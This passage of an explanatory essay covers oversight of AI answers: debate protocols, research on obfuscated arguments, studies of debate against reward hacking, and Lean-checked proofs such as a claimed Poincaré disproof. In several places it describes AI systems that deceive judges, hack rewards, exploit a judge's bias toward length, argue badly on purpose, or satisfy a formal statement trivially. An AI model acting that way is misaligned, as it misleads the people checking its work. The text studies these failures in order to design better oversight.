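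If every oracle gives the same false result, the referee has no disagreement to investigate. Refereed delegation therefore needs at least one honest and accurate oracle. The engineers must also specify the computation exactly, so that each step has only one correct result.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar method, called debate, in 2018 for questions that require human judgment. One AI defends an answer and another attacks it. The critic picks out a weak part of the argument, the defender breaks that part into smaller claims, and they continue until a human judge can assess the remaining claim directly. The judge needs to examine only one path through an argument that may be far too long to read.

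This assumes that the critic can find the weak part. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem now known as obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even if the opponent knows that one exists. The paper proposes having the opponent estimate the probability of each claim instead of identifying a flaw. The debate can then establish true answers if the argument for them is stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

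*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kinds of question. Suppose everyone agrees that a new alloy is suitable if a majority of the 99 published tests of it are sound and favourable. Oracle A says that 66 are. If the alloy is unsuitable, at most 49 tests are sound and favourable, so A is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Oracle B then picks one of the 66 at random, it has a better than one in four chance of finding a false claim.

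If A says that only 50 tests are sound and favourable, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and B might have to examine all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets B object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case A loses, so A must find an argument that would survive a few errors.

Each test may itself need a further argument, so the debate can go several levels deep. With three levels and a one in four chance at each, B has at least a one in 64 chance of finding a false claim at the bottom in any one debate. Over about 300 debates, B would have a 99 per cent chance of finding one. If every claim had 99 parts, checking every claim at the bottom would take almost a million checks.

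Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters in this protocol, apart from a small chance that random sampling misses every false claim. The earlier version guaranteed only that some reply could beat each dishonest strategy, but that reply might be complicated and depend on the lie. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these questions if it uses people only for yes-or-no judgments.

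The restriction on sensitive arguments excludes many arguments. An argument that all 99 links of a chain are sound fails if any one link does, so it is maximally sensitive, and B can do no better than check them all. Long mathematical proofs have the same structure. The theory also treats the human judge's answers as correct by definition, but real judges make mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit.

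### Does debate work in practice?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version, the model earned a reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned to convince the judge that wrong solutions were right, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost.

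The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the rewards came from the correct answers. Debate's larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak. Without correct answers, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

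Some judges gain nothing from a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Debate made the judge better at telling right from wrong answers in three pairs and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

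People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges, on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgments. With AI judges, the effects ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy, and most settings showed no comparable gain.

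Debate also relies on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found some support for this, since models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. But they sometimes produced more elaborate and better arguments for the side they didn't believe.

These results suggest using a second oracle as a critic instead of a second voter. If A reports that the bridge is safe, the engineers can reward B for finding a fault in A's reasoning. One correct objection, such as a girder that A left out, is more useful than any number of matching reports because the engineers can inspect the girder. But if B also relied on the faulty handbook, it won't notice the handbook's error. And if B wants the bridge opened more than it wants to win, it can deliberately argue badly.

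### Answers that carry their own check

The engineers can check a mathematical proof directly, so they don't need an honest oracle or agreement from a second one. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called a checker tests every step of a proof.

On 4 December 2026, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal AI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that every smooth space topologically equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. Two spaces are topologically equivalent if some continuous matching pairs up their points and is also continuous in reverse. They are smoothly equivalent if some matching is smooth in both directions.

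GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³. This function matches the number line with itself continuously in both directions, but its reverse, the cube root, has a vertical tangent at zero and so isn't smooth there. The two copies of the line still match smoothly through y = x. To disprove the conjecture, the model had to find a space for which no matching is smooth.

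One such space is enough to disprove the conjecture, and the Lean proof establishes that one exists. The checker accepted the proof with no missing steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's standard axioms. The papers also contain results that the Lean proof doesn't cover, including one that there are infinitely many such spaces. They prove the main result a second way too, using a theory that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. This second proof had not been formalized in Lean when Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, invited readers to set their own AIs to work on it. The first proof is enough to show that the conjecture is false, even if nobody formalizes the second.

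The checker can't verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. An oracle asked to prove that every bridge on a list is safe could define the list as empty, and Lean would accept the proof. So somebody has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

Checking a theorem's statement before its proof can save a lot of reading. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) counted 327,902 lines in the files released with the proof, but the statement takes only a few. It says that not every smooth four-dimensional space with the same basic shape as the sphere, in a technical sense called homotopy equivalence, is smoothly equivalent to the sphere. The audit compared this statement with the standard conjecture first, then examined the definitions used inside the proof. This order makes sense because Lean checks that the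 theorem follows, so a strange definition inside the proof can't make the theorem false, whereas one in the statement could change what the theorem means.

Even a short statement can take expertise to read. This one doesn't require the space to be compact, which roughly means finite in extent and without missing points. The omission creates no counterexamples, because a four-dimensional space that isn't compact can't be homotopy equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere, but it takes a topologist to know that.

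Several oracles can help with this reading. The engineers could ask each oracle to explain the formal statement in plain language, or reward it for finding a trivial way to satisfy the statement. The oracles might all overlook the same trick, but people can examine a few lines themselves, and they can easily confirm any trick that one oracle finds.

The engineers could ask for a Lean proof that the bridge will survive eighty years of traffic. The proof would start from assumptions about the steel, the traffic and the wind, and Lean would check every step. If the figure for the steel's strength came from the faulty handbook, the bridge could collapse even though the proof was valid.
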